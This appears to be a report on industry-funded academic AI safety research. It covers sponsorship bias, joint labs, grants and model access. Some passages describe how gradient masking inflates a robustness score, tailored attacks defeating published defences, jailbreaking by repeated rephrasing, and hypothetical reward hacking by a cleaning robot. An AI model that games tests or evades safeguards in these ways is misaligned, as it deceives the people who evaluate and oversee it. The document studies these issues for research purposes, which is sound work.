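The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, but people who choose industry may already have decided to publish less, which earlier trends would not show. Akcigit and colleagues also didn't separate safety from other subjects or observe work that stayed inside the company. A safety researcher who publishes 65% less but fixes a widely used model could be doing more good than before, even though other developers learn less from the work.

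### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Medicine has much more evidence on whether sponsors influence what researchers find. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers on the subject. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

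Studies of drugs and devices were more likely to favour the product if its manufacturer paid for them than if they were independent, with a risk ratio of 1.27. For example, if 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results 17% less often (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks on a study's methods couldn't explain the bias. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, suggests that a well-run study can still mislead if the sponsor compares its drug with an unsuitable alternative or leaves disappointing results unpublished.

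These are comparisons, not natural experiments. Companies may fund trials mainly when they have good reason to think a drug works, which would produce favourable results without any bias. Such selection is a weaker explanation for the mismatch between results and conclusions.

Combining industry funding with other sources may slightly reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But highly cited trials are an unusual group, and the mixed-funding trials may have tested treatments whose benefits were less certain.

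Sponsors can also delay or block publication. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole surveyed 1,060 German academics for *Delay and Secrecy* (2014). As Bikard and colleagues report, the expected probability of a publication delay was 33% with industry sponsorship and 14% without it, and the expected probability of a partial or complete ban on publishing was 35% with sponsorship and 11% without it. Academics who accept sponsorship may already work on more commercial subjects, so sponsorship may not be responsible for the whole difference.

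### What carries over to AI safety

The medical evidence applies best when a safety study tests the sponsor's own product. If a company pays a university to test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, the academics are in much the same position as doctors running a drug trial. The company can suggest weak attacks, choose an outdated rival for comparison, or discourage the academics from publishing a bad result. They could also report truthfully that the chatbot resisted 98% of single attempts but say little about how often it complied after twenty.

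Such bias would be harder to detect in AI than in medicine, because records of company support are patchier. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid. But outsiders can often repeat a test on a public chatbot for far less than a drug trial costs.

Most robustness research differs from drug trials because it doesn't evaluate a sponsor's product. For example, a group might develop a way to make image classifiers resist altered pictures and test it on public data. The sponsor may still influence which problems the group studies and what it publishes, but we can't estimate how much from the risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable drug trials. Even within medicine, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about how company funding affects basic science. The drug comparison does apply if the sponsor sells the defence that the group is testing.

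Industry funding doesn't always bias results in the sponsor's favour, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs, and found larger benefits in the independent experiments than in the sponsored ones. The sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for the independent studies. Sponsored experiments may have found smaller benefits because companies need to know whether a drug works before paying for human trials. An AI company testing a model before release has a similar reason to want accurate results, at least in private.

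The German figures on delay probably don't apply directly to AI, because life-science companies often want time to apply for patents. An AI company is more likely to worry about competitors, or about criminals exploiting a flaw before the company can fix it.

### Testing partnerships in AI

These causal studies measure papers, patents, startups, funding and pay. None measures safety research, so they can't show whether partnerships lead to more of it than would otherwise exist, or whether safety is catching up with capability.

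Programmes that give academics computing power or model access could fill this gap. If a programme has more qualified applicants than places, it can choose among them by lottery. If it ranks applicants, an evaluator can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below, who should be nearly as good. The University of Florida, for example, funded 20 of 133 AI proposals. Comparing the five lowest-ranked winners with the five highest-ranked losers would involve only ten groups, so a funder would need to combine data from many rounds.

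A company could also give universities access to a model in stages. Researchers could then use the groups still waiting to estimate what the first groups would have done without access, provided the company hadn't chosen its favourites to go first.

Investigators could apply Bikard and colleagues' method to AI without any cooperation from companies. AI researchers sometimes report the same weakness in a model within weeks of each other, and an investigator could look for pairs of teams in which only one had a company partner. Comparing the number of safety and capability papers that each team's academics wrote over the next few years would test the partnership's effect on both.

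## Joint labs and joint papers on safety and robustness

The record of an individual partnership shows who paid, who led the work, what it found, who used it, and what capability research went on alongside, though not what would have happened without the partnership. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab is a useful first case because it ran for almost a decade and outsiders publicly criticised one of its best-known robustness papers.

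### The MIT-IBM lab

IBM's $240 million was to fund research by IBM and MIT scientists, according to MIT News' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*. Each side supplied a co-chair, and researchers on both sides could propose projects in four areas: algorithms, hardware, uses in industry, and ways to spread the economic benefits of AI. Safety wasn't one of the four, although the plans mentioned robust learning, the privacy of medical data and the ethics of AI. The lab's scientists were to publish their work, and another stated aim was to encourage MIT staff and students to start companies based on it.

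Other companies can join the lab as members and help to pay for projects. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of 55 active projects and describes 11 projects in some detail. Sorted by their main purpose, they look like this:

| Main purpose | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Reducing errors or misplaced trust | Measuring a language model's uncertainty; teaching people when to rely on an AI assistant |
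| Partly that | Making predictions obey physical laws; building agents that plan, and ask a person when in serious doubt |
| New abilities or uses | Image recognition; choosing training data for language models; linking language to sight and sound (two projects); designing drug molecules; pricing bids; tracking wildlife |

On this reading, two to four of the 11 projects are safety research. That share is higher than the 12% Strauss and colleagues found for university papers on generative AI, but the lab chose these projects to show itself at its best, and another reader could sort them differently.

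The uncertainty project, by Navid Azizan of MIT and two IBM researchers, is the easiest to defend as safety research. A language model can give different answers to the same question because the model is uncertain or because there are several ways to put the same fact. "Paris" and "the French capital" differ only in wording, while "Paris" and "Lyon" contradict each other. The project looks inside the model for signs that distinguish the two cases, so that users know when to distrust an answer.

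IBM has used some of this kind of work. The annual report lists "quantifying reliability for safety and fairness" among the lab's contributions to Granite, IBM's family of language models. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, David Cox, the lab's IBM director, describes Granite functions that check whether an answer is invented before a user sees it. This supports the argument that partnerships help companies adopt safety methods. The evidence would be stronger if IBM had traced those functions to particular joint papers or reported how many invented answers they catch.

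The lab's capability work is easier to trace. Song Han of MIT and Chuang Gan of IBM developed ways to compress language models, one of which cut memory use to a quarter and tripled the speed. Han argues that smaller models also protect privacy, because a business can run them on its own machines. That's a benefit, but a model on a customer's machine is also harder for its developer to monitor or withdraw.

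The lab has moved closer to IBM's products over time. Cox recalls that its early work was more speculative and says the route from research to production has since changed radically. MIT's *Creating AI that matters* (2025) reports that by October 2025 most of the lab's projects were meant to produce or use new features and products for IBM, the member companies or other real-world applications. If Askell and colleagues are right about incentives, a lab like this will mostly do safety work that helps customers.

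IBM and MIT announced a successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, in April 2026. *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (Sazinsky, 2026) reproduces the start of the announcement. The lab's three focus areas are AI, algorithms and quantum computing, so safety still has no area of its own. Each area has one leader from MIT and one from IBM. MIT says the AI plans include small and efficient language models, and business systems for settings where "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential".

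### What the lab's record leaves out

*MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, by the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, reports that the first lab funded over 210 projects and more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers. The projects led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, and industry members put 54 of the lab's innovations to use. These totals don't separate safety work from capability work.

They also illustrate why published cases favour successes. Even if each of the 54 innovations came from a different project, about three quarters of the projects produced nothing that a member used. Many of those were presumably good science, and some probably failed. Cox says it is now clear which early projects succeeded, but there is no matching list of the ones that didn't. If two of 20 safety projects produced useful methods and the other 18 failed, an outsider would mostly hear about the two.

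Even a complete list of failures wouldn't show what the lab's 150 or so MIT faculty members would have done without IBM. Cox says one of them likes working with IBM because the company "drives him toward interesting problems", which suggests that the partnership may change what academics study as well as fund work they had already planned. But the remark comes second-hand from the company's side, and an interesting problem could be about safety or about faster software.

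### The CLEVER robustness score

Altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers usually measured robustness by attacking a classifier and recording how large a change they needed. If an attack works with a change of 0.6, the smallest change that would work is 0.6 or less, but a better attack might need only 0.1. A security guarantee has to establish a size below which no attack can succeed.

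Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to estimate that size, the CLEVER score. A classifier gives every possible label a number and picks the label with the highest. The margin is the gap between the number for the chosen label and the number for the label an attacker wants. An attack succeeds when it closes the gap, so

CLEVER score = margin ÷ estimated fastest rate at which the margin can change nearby

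With a margin of 2 and a rate of 4, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the rate really is never above 4, a change smaller than 0.5 takes away less than 2, and the label stays the same. (The score can't exceed the radius of the region around the picture in which the rate was estimated, since the margin might change faster further out.)

The margin is easy to read off, but the rate is hard to find because the fastest change could be anywhere in the region, and an ImageNet picture consists of about 150,000 numbers. So the team measured the rate at 1,024 random points, kept the highest value, and did this 500 times. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to estimate the highest possible rate from those 500 values. They found that 50 or 100 rounds were usually enough. On the slowest of the three large networks they tested, 100 rounds take about 15 minutes per picture and target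 label on one graphics card.

The team compared the scores with a strong attack on the three networks, using 100 ImageNet pictures and random target labels:

| Network | Average change the attack needed | Average CLEVER score | Pictures with a score above the attack's change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

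On average, the scores are below the attack's changes, as they should be. But for every picture in the last column, the score was definitely too high, because the attack fooled the network with a change smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues note that the difference was fairly small in these cases.

CLEVER is connected to the MIT-IBM lab but is not solely the lab's work. Its eight authors were at MIT, the University of California, Davis, IBM and Tencent. The two joint first authors were at MIT and Davis, and the last author was at MIT, so academics seem to have led the work. The lab and another MIT programme partly supported the two MIT authors, and the US National Science Foundation supported the two at Davis. The lab lists the paper among its publications, but Weng and colleagues posted it in January 2018, less than five months after IBM and MIT announced the lab, so they may well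 have started before any of the lab's money arrived.

### Goodfellow's criticism and the reply

Within three months, Goodfellow (2018), a researcher at Google, criticized the score in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He described a simple way to get a high score for a vulnerable network by rounding the picture's values before they enter the network.

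If the rounding turns both 0.41 and 0.47 into 0.5, changing a value from 0.41 to 0.47 has no effect on the network, so the measured rate of change is zero. Random points almost always fall on these flat stretches, so CLEVER scores the network as if the margin never changed. In the example with a margin of 2 and a true rate of 4, the score would jump from 0.5 to its upper limit, 5 in the team's experiments. Yet the network is about as easy to fool as before, since an attacker only has to push the values across a rounding step.

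The theory behind CLEVER excludes sudden jumps, so a defender of the score could call this example unfair. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theory allows. If the ramps are narrow enough, the random points will still almost always miss them.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network hides the gradients (rates of change) that attacks and tests rely on. It can also happen by accident, when a computer rounds a very small gradient to zero. Goodfellow's main practical worry was that CLEVER, which only estimates a bound, gives no warning of masking, so someone with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the test has failed.

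Five of the original authors and a new IBM colleague replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They used a technique that other researchers had developed for attacking masked networks. It still rounds the picture but ignores the rounding step when calculating the rate of change. When they tested this on a 121-layer network, masking no longer inflated the average score for random target labels, which was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with fewer colours and 0.278 with compressed pictures.

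They also argued that CLEVER is for designers who know how their own network works, and that their method of calculating gradients avoids some of the numerical problems. They concluded that their results "remedy the concerns".

That goes too far. The reply deals well with masking that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users knew what was hiding the gradients and could work around it. Testing two familiar kinds of image processing doesn't address the harder case of masking that nobody has noticed. CLEVER also still gives only an estimate, not a guarantee.

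The partnership itself went rather well, though. The team published its method and code, a competitor's employee found a serious flaw, and the team improved the method within months. If IBM had kept the score for internal use, its engineers could have relied on it for years without anyone pointing out the flaw. The joint lab again partly supported the reply's two MIT authors, so it also paid for some of the repair.

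### Measuring robustness since CLEVER

Gradient masking remained a problem. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says that researchers who suspected it designed a stronger attack for that particular network, which was slow and had no obvious method. The paper proposes measuring how much masking a network has instead of treating it as present or absent.

Weng and Zhang, of the CLEVER team, later worked with others on different methods, including CROWN, that calculate a true lower bound by tracking how far each layer's output could move. These bounds are guarantees, but for very large networks they are often too low to be useful.

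For language models, testing still depends mostly on attacks, and weak attacks still make defences look good. In 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they tailored attacks to 12 recent defences. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The mixed team showed publicly that popular defences don't work, which a single developer has little reason to do.

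### The Dutch ROBUST programme

IBM and MIT chose their lab's subjects themselves, whereas a public funder helped make trustworthy AI the theme of the Dutch ROBUST programme from the start. ROBUST belongs to the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a network of joint labs between Dutch universities, companies and public bodies.

The ten-year programme has a budget of €87.3 million. The Dutch research council is paying €25 million as part of an initiative on explainable and trustworthy AI, and the economics ministry is paying €7.5 million, according to AIhub's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023). Companies and research institutions also contribute. ICAI's *About the ROBUST program* counts 19 companies that help fund it and 17 research institutions.

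ROBUST planned to set up 17 new labs with ten PhD students each. It would recruit 85 students first and another 85 five years later, according to the University of Amsterdam's *ROBUST AI programme receives additional €25 million in funding* (2023). A Dutch PhD usually takes about four years, so even the first group has had little time to finish, and it's too early to judge the programme by its graduates.

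ICAI uses "trustworthy" broadly, listing six dimensions: accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. A lab that makes a medical model more accurate therefore fits the programme's theme, even if it does nothing a safety researcher would recognise as safety research.

ICAI's *ROBUST Publications 2024* (2024) begins with a joint lab called TrustworthyAI in MRI. The first three papers listed for it are about mapping the brain with a generative model, estimating medical maps directly from raw scanner data, and classifying nerve tumours before surgery. Judging by their titles, all three extend what AI can do for doctors. The papers may also deal with errors or uncertainty in ways the titles don't reveal, but the lab has little visible safety output despite its name.

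Better tumour diagnosis could save more lives than another paper on image classifiers. But anyone who counts all 17 labs as safety labs because of the programme's name will overestimate how much safety research the money paid for.

The examples ICAI publicises are also mostly practical. Its *Featured Impacts* include privacy in the AI systems of the telecoms company KPN, the use of AI research in clinics, and the use of AI to reduce delays. Privacy counts as safety research only under a broad definition.

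ROBUST could still provide better evidence than most partnerships. ICAI expected to have 46 labs once ROBUST's 17 opened, so it had or had planned 29 others in the same country with much the same structure. An investigator could compare the share of safety papers in the two groups. If the share were much higher in ROBUST's labs, the funder's condition might be the reason. But the teams that applied for the trustworthy AI money may already have been more interested in safety, so the investigator would also need to compare the two groups' earlier papers.

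### A shared agenda without a joint lab

A joint paper can sometimes influence safety research more than a lab does. In 2016 six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned general worries about AI into five problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Their running example was a cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
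| --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess instead of cleaning it |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask a person about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a dangerous factory floor |

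*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) offered an agenda and few new results, so its influence lies in what others did with it. Scalable oversight, for example, is now a standard name for a field of safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the six people who wrote the paper, worked with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences, an important step towards RLHF. Amodei and Chris Olah, another co-author, later helped to found Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt, also a co-author, became a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote a successor agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), again with both university and company authors.

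The same history includes a lot of capability work. RLHF helped to make chatbots commercially successful, and Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world. The six already cared about these problems and would probably have worked on them anyway, so it would be wrong to credit or blame a single paper for all this. The paper may have made the subject more respectable, since a student could now tell a sceptical supervisor that people at Google and Stanford took it seriously. That effect is plausible but almost impossible to measure.

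### A shared safety test

Companies and universities can also build tests together. MLCommons, a consortium with members from both, released AILuminate in December 2024. It gives a chatbot thousands of prompts from 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and dangerous advice, and uses other AI models to judge whether the answers are acceptable. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't simply train their models to pass.

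A shared test is useful because a company that designs its own can choose the questions its model handles best. Universities and competitors have less reason to allow that. But some of the companies that help run MLCommons also make the chatbots it grades, so they share an interest in a test that doesn't make those chatbots look too bad.

The grades are also partly relative. AILuminate has five, from "poor" to "excellent", and most depend on how a chatbot's rate of bad answers compares with that of reference models. Suppose the reference models give 20 bad answers per 1,000 prompts and a new chatbot gives 18. The chatbot gets the middle grade, "good", because it is about as safe as the reference models. If the reference models improved to five bad answers per 1,000, the same chatbot would get the lowest grade.

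## Company grants, credits and model access for academic safety research

A company can support academic safety research by giving researchers money, credits, or access to a model that outsiders can't normally use, without running a joint lab or having its staff co-author the papers. The main programmes mix these in different proportions, and most are open to nonprofits as well as universities.

| Programme | Amount | What researchers get | Who runs it |
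| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | Cash | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Over $10 million | Cash | An outside administrator until 2025, then the companies' industry body |
| NextGenAI, 2025 | $50 million | Cash, computing money, API credits | OpenAI |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Over £27 million | Cash, sometimes with computing power and expert help | A UK government institute |
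| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Not announced | A stipend, API credits, a mentor | OpenAI |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, 2026 | Up to £300 million | £100 million of public money; the rest is credits, access and support | An independent nonprofit |

(An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's own program send prompts to a company's model and receive its answers.)

### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

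OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Later that year, it launched a grant programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Suggested topics included interpretability, scalable oversight, and whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor.

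Applicants didn't need experience in alignment research, and OpenAI particularly wanted newcomers. Funding newcomers is a sensible way to get research that wouldn't otherwise exist, because an established safety group would probably have continued its work with other funding. Comparing the winners' papers from before and after the grants would show whether this worked.

It isn't clear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI. A reader commenting on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* put Schmidt's share at half or more but gave no source.

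OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. A few days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. One of them said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or something else. A university will struggle to check a company's pledge of computing power if even a team inside the company couldn't tell what it had been promised.

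OpenAI's grants continued after the team closed. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an award that November, six months after the closure. The money pays for one doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to study how language models reason internally. Venhoff's own research agenda formed the core of the proposal, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have set the research question in this case.

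Oxford puts the acceptance rate for OpenAI's grants below 2%. If OpenAI made 50 awards of $200,000 each, it must have turned down at least 2,450 applicants. That would leave many applicants who narrowly missed out to compare with the winners.

OpenAI has since closed more safety teams, including AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026). OpenAI launched the fellowship two months later. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and each fellow must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, according to OpenAI (2026). Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

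A fellow with API credits can't replace a safety team that works on unreleased models. If a company adds ten fellows and loses ten internal researchers, a count of academic partnerships will include only the fellows. But researchers may continue their safety work after their team closes, particularly if they move to other teams at the same company.

Anthropic also began a safety fellowship in 2024 and has given API credits to outside researchers. Mace AI (2026) is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The student's lab studies interpretability and ways to evaluate AI agents. Mace AI sells tests of AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in safety research, but it could also prefer findings that suggest agents need testing.

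### How much of NextGenAI concerns safety

NextGenAI is worth five times as much as the Superalignment grants, but safety is a small part of the work OpenAI has announced for it. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) lists 13 universities and university systems, a children's hospital and a public library as partners, and gives nine examples of their work. In the only example that mentions alignment, researchers at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital plan to speed up diagnosis and improve AI's "alignment with human values in medical decision-making". Other examples include transcribing rare books at Oxford and teaching AI literacy at Texas A&M. The University of Michigan says its joint projects focus on AI applications that benefit society.

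One of the nine examples concerns safety, but this doesn't show how much of the $50 million goes to safety research. A ninth would be about $5.6 million, though the real figure could be close to zero. It could also be higher, since MIT's staff and students can use the credits to train and fine-tune models, and some may choose to study safety.

The remaining money doesn't count as capability research either. Transcribing old books, for example, doesn't make a model more capable, though it does give OpenAI another customer who knows how to use its products.

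### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund supports only safety and security research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

In the first round, the fund invited researchers to apply. Its administrator, the Meridian Institute, promised to make the results public, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the second round, an open competition, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 winners from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists them.

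Four of the 11 winners are universities. Caltech is working on detecting dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones, and Morgan State is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. Illinois is testing the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. If every project got the same amount, the universities received about $1.8 million in total. The others are mostly nonprofits and small companies.

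The AI Safety Fund offered cybersecurity applicants terms that were fairly good for independent research. Its request for proposals, *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It said critics of the funders could win grants, and it favoured open-source release unless that would be dangerous or invade someone's privacy. But projects had to study deployed models, so the grants didn't help researchers find faults before release.

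The fund was also slow. Cybersecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025, and the Forum announced the winners on 11 December, though it may have told them earlier. A test designed for one generation of models could easily be out of date by then.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since. There's no sign that this has changed which projects get funded. But academics seeking money from the fund for research that could embarrass OpenAI now have to apply to a body that OpenAI helped to found.

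Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two tests, both supported by the fund, of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. One has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virology, some with original microscope images, and is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. The other has about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria and had not been released, pending a review of whether publication could cause harm. A nonprofit, SecureBio, made the first and a small company, Nemesys Insights, made the second, so the tests are evidence that company money produces safety research, but not that industry-academic partnerships do.

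The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio are also funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out a biological procedure. One group gets an AI model and the other gets only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This limits publication, but it is much better than letting the companies decide.

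### Company money in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project does more to separate the companies' money from the choice of projects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and later added £12 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the addition. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes, and several philanthropists, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

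AISI chooses the projects. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that AISI's reviewers had already vetted. This is about as close as any of these programmes comes to showing what would have happened without the company. Without the grant, some approved projects would have gone unfunded in that round. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those projects might have found other funders later and AISI might have found another backer.

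OpenAI wants outsiders to do this work because it thinks companies are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds. The Alignment Project therefore funds subjects such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. If today's alignment methods stop working on more capable systems, some of this research could prove more valuable than another test of a current chatbot. Most of it probably won't be useful to a company soon, so it suits universities, which are freer to pursue it.

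The funding may not last. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But the project's own page says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, and that AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A university that wants to hire a new professor or take on several PhD students needs more certainty about future funding.

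### The agreements of October 2026

Two agreements in October 2026 were with public-interest bodies outside universities. OpenAI announced one with NASK in Warsaw on 23 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*, describes NASK as a state-owned research institute whose AI Safety Research Center serves as Poland's AI safety institute. According to the OECD, NASK announced the centre in December 2024 and formed it from its earlier AI division. OpenAI and NASK plan to test advanced models, look for weaknesses and improve safeguards.

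There isn't much to evaluate yet in OpenAI's deal with Poland's NASK. OpenAI describes it as an agreement "to explore collaboration", and had disclosed no budget, timetable, first projects or testing methods, according to EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research* (2026).

Under an earlier arrangement between them, NASK's cyber-response team, CERT Polska, got access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models in July. Stanciuc reports that, according to OpenAI, the models helped the team identify six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software, all now fixed. The access clearly made a practical difference, but the team used it to make routers safer rather than to research how to make AI safer. The work also demonstrated capability, since a model that helps defenders find flaws could help attackers too.

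The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab a day later. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that works with universities, companies and public bodies.

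Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share isn't cash. Two thirds of the headline £300 million therefore can't be spent on biologists' salaries or lab equipment. The same month, NVIDIA pledged $250 million to UK AI safety research, also as computing power.

The list price of credits can exceed both what they cost the company and what they save the lab. For example, credits listed at £100,000 might cost the company £40,000 to supply and go to a lab that would otherwise have spent only £20,000 on that model (these figures are invented). The company can still announce a £100,000 contribution. A lab that needs a huge amount of computing might value the credits at their full price. Credits also tie a lab to the donor's models, which is a drawback if the lab wants to compare them with those of other companies.

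The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats early and to speed up vaccines and treatments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company's access programme includes GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, and covers work such as modelling epidemics. Hendrycks and Mazeika's category of systemic safety could include this work, because better vaccines would limit the damage if someone used AI to make a pathogen. But vaccines are also useful against natural diseases, and a better AI system for biology is a capability advance. Classifying the whole £300 million as safety therefore requires a very broad definition of the term.

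### What each level of access allows

API access is enough for many safety questions. For example, a university group can test whether a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison will do so after twenty rephrased requests. The group can write the requests, send them thousands of times and count the answers. The virology test works in much the same way. Credits help pay for large experiments, but the group is still testing what any paying customer could. It can't see whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, and the company may change the model or the filter during the study.

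Deeper access lets researchers look inside a model, read its full reasoning, or test a version without its usual safeguards. They need this access to find out whether a closed model presents a statement as true while internally representing it as false. The Superalignment grants invited this kind of work, which they called an AI lie detector. Academics can try to build one using models anyone can download, but it might not work on the closed models most people use.

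Google DeepMind gives AISI some deeper access under a memorandum signed in December 2025. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two publish findings together. Their research covers how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, how AI affects people's wellbeing, and what it might do to jobs. Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an outsider with ordinary API access might be monitoring the summary rather than the reasoning itself.

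Deployment data are records of what people do with a model and how it responds. Researchers need them to work out how much harm a known fault causes. Suppose researchers find through an API that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations about a certain drug. If people have 100 million conversations with it a day and one in 10,000 is about the drug, it gives that advice in 500 conversations a day. If only one in a million is about the drug, the number is five. A university can measure the 5%, but usually only the company can measure how often the drug comes up.

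None of the programmes that directly fund universities lists deployment data among its benefits. Privacy is one good reason to withhold such data, although a company could run an academic's analysis itself and release only the totals. Isaac and Larter don't specify which data Google DeepMind shares with AISI.

The deeper arrangements described here are with public institutes. OpenAI has worked with the American and British institutes to test safeguards against biological misuse and find security flaws in its products, and says this has led to practical improvements. Public institutes are useful partners because they can handle secrets and don't depend on publishing papers. But a university group can pursue a question for years without a minister asking for results, and companies miss that advantage when their model access agreements exclude universities.

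### Government and philanthropic funding

Public funders can pay universities for safety research without needing a company's agreement. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications. The first phase was worth £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The programme covers risks to hospitals, financial markets and other systems that use AI. If Askell and colleagues are right about incentives, companies would probably spend too little on these risks.

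Another British programme, the AISI Challenge Fund, offers academics and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000. The AI Security Institute asks applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Company programmes could usefully ask for the same, although every applicant has a reason to claim that their research needs the money.

The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme has funded university safety research with help from Open Philanthropy. Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reports that the state has also launched a statewide centre at this public university to test frontier systems independently. Public money would let the centre choose its own tests, but it would still need the companies' cooperation to test a model before release or look inside a closed one.

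Some grant programs combine company and philanthropic money. Eric Schmidt or his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, contributed to the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so crediting all the resulting research to companies would overstate how much of it they paid for.

### Cost per project

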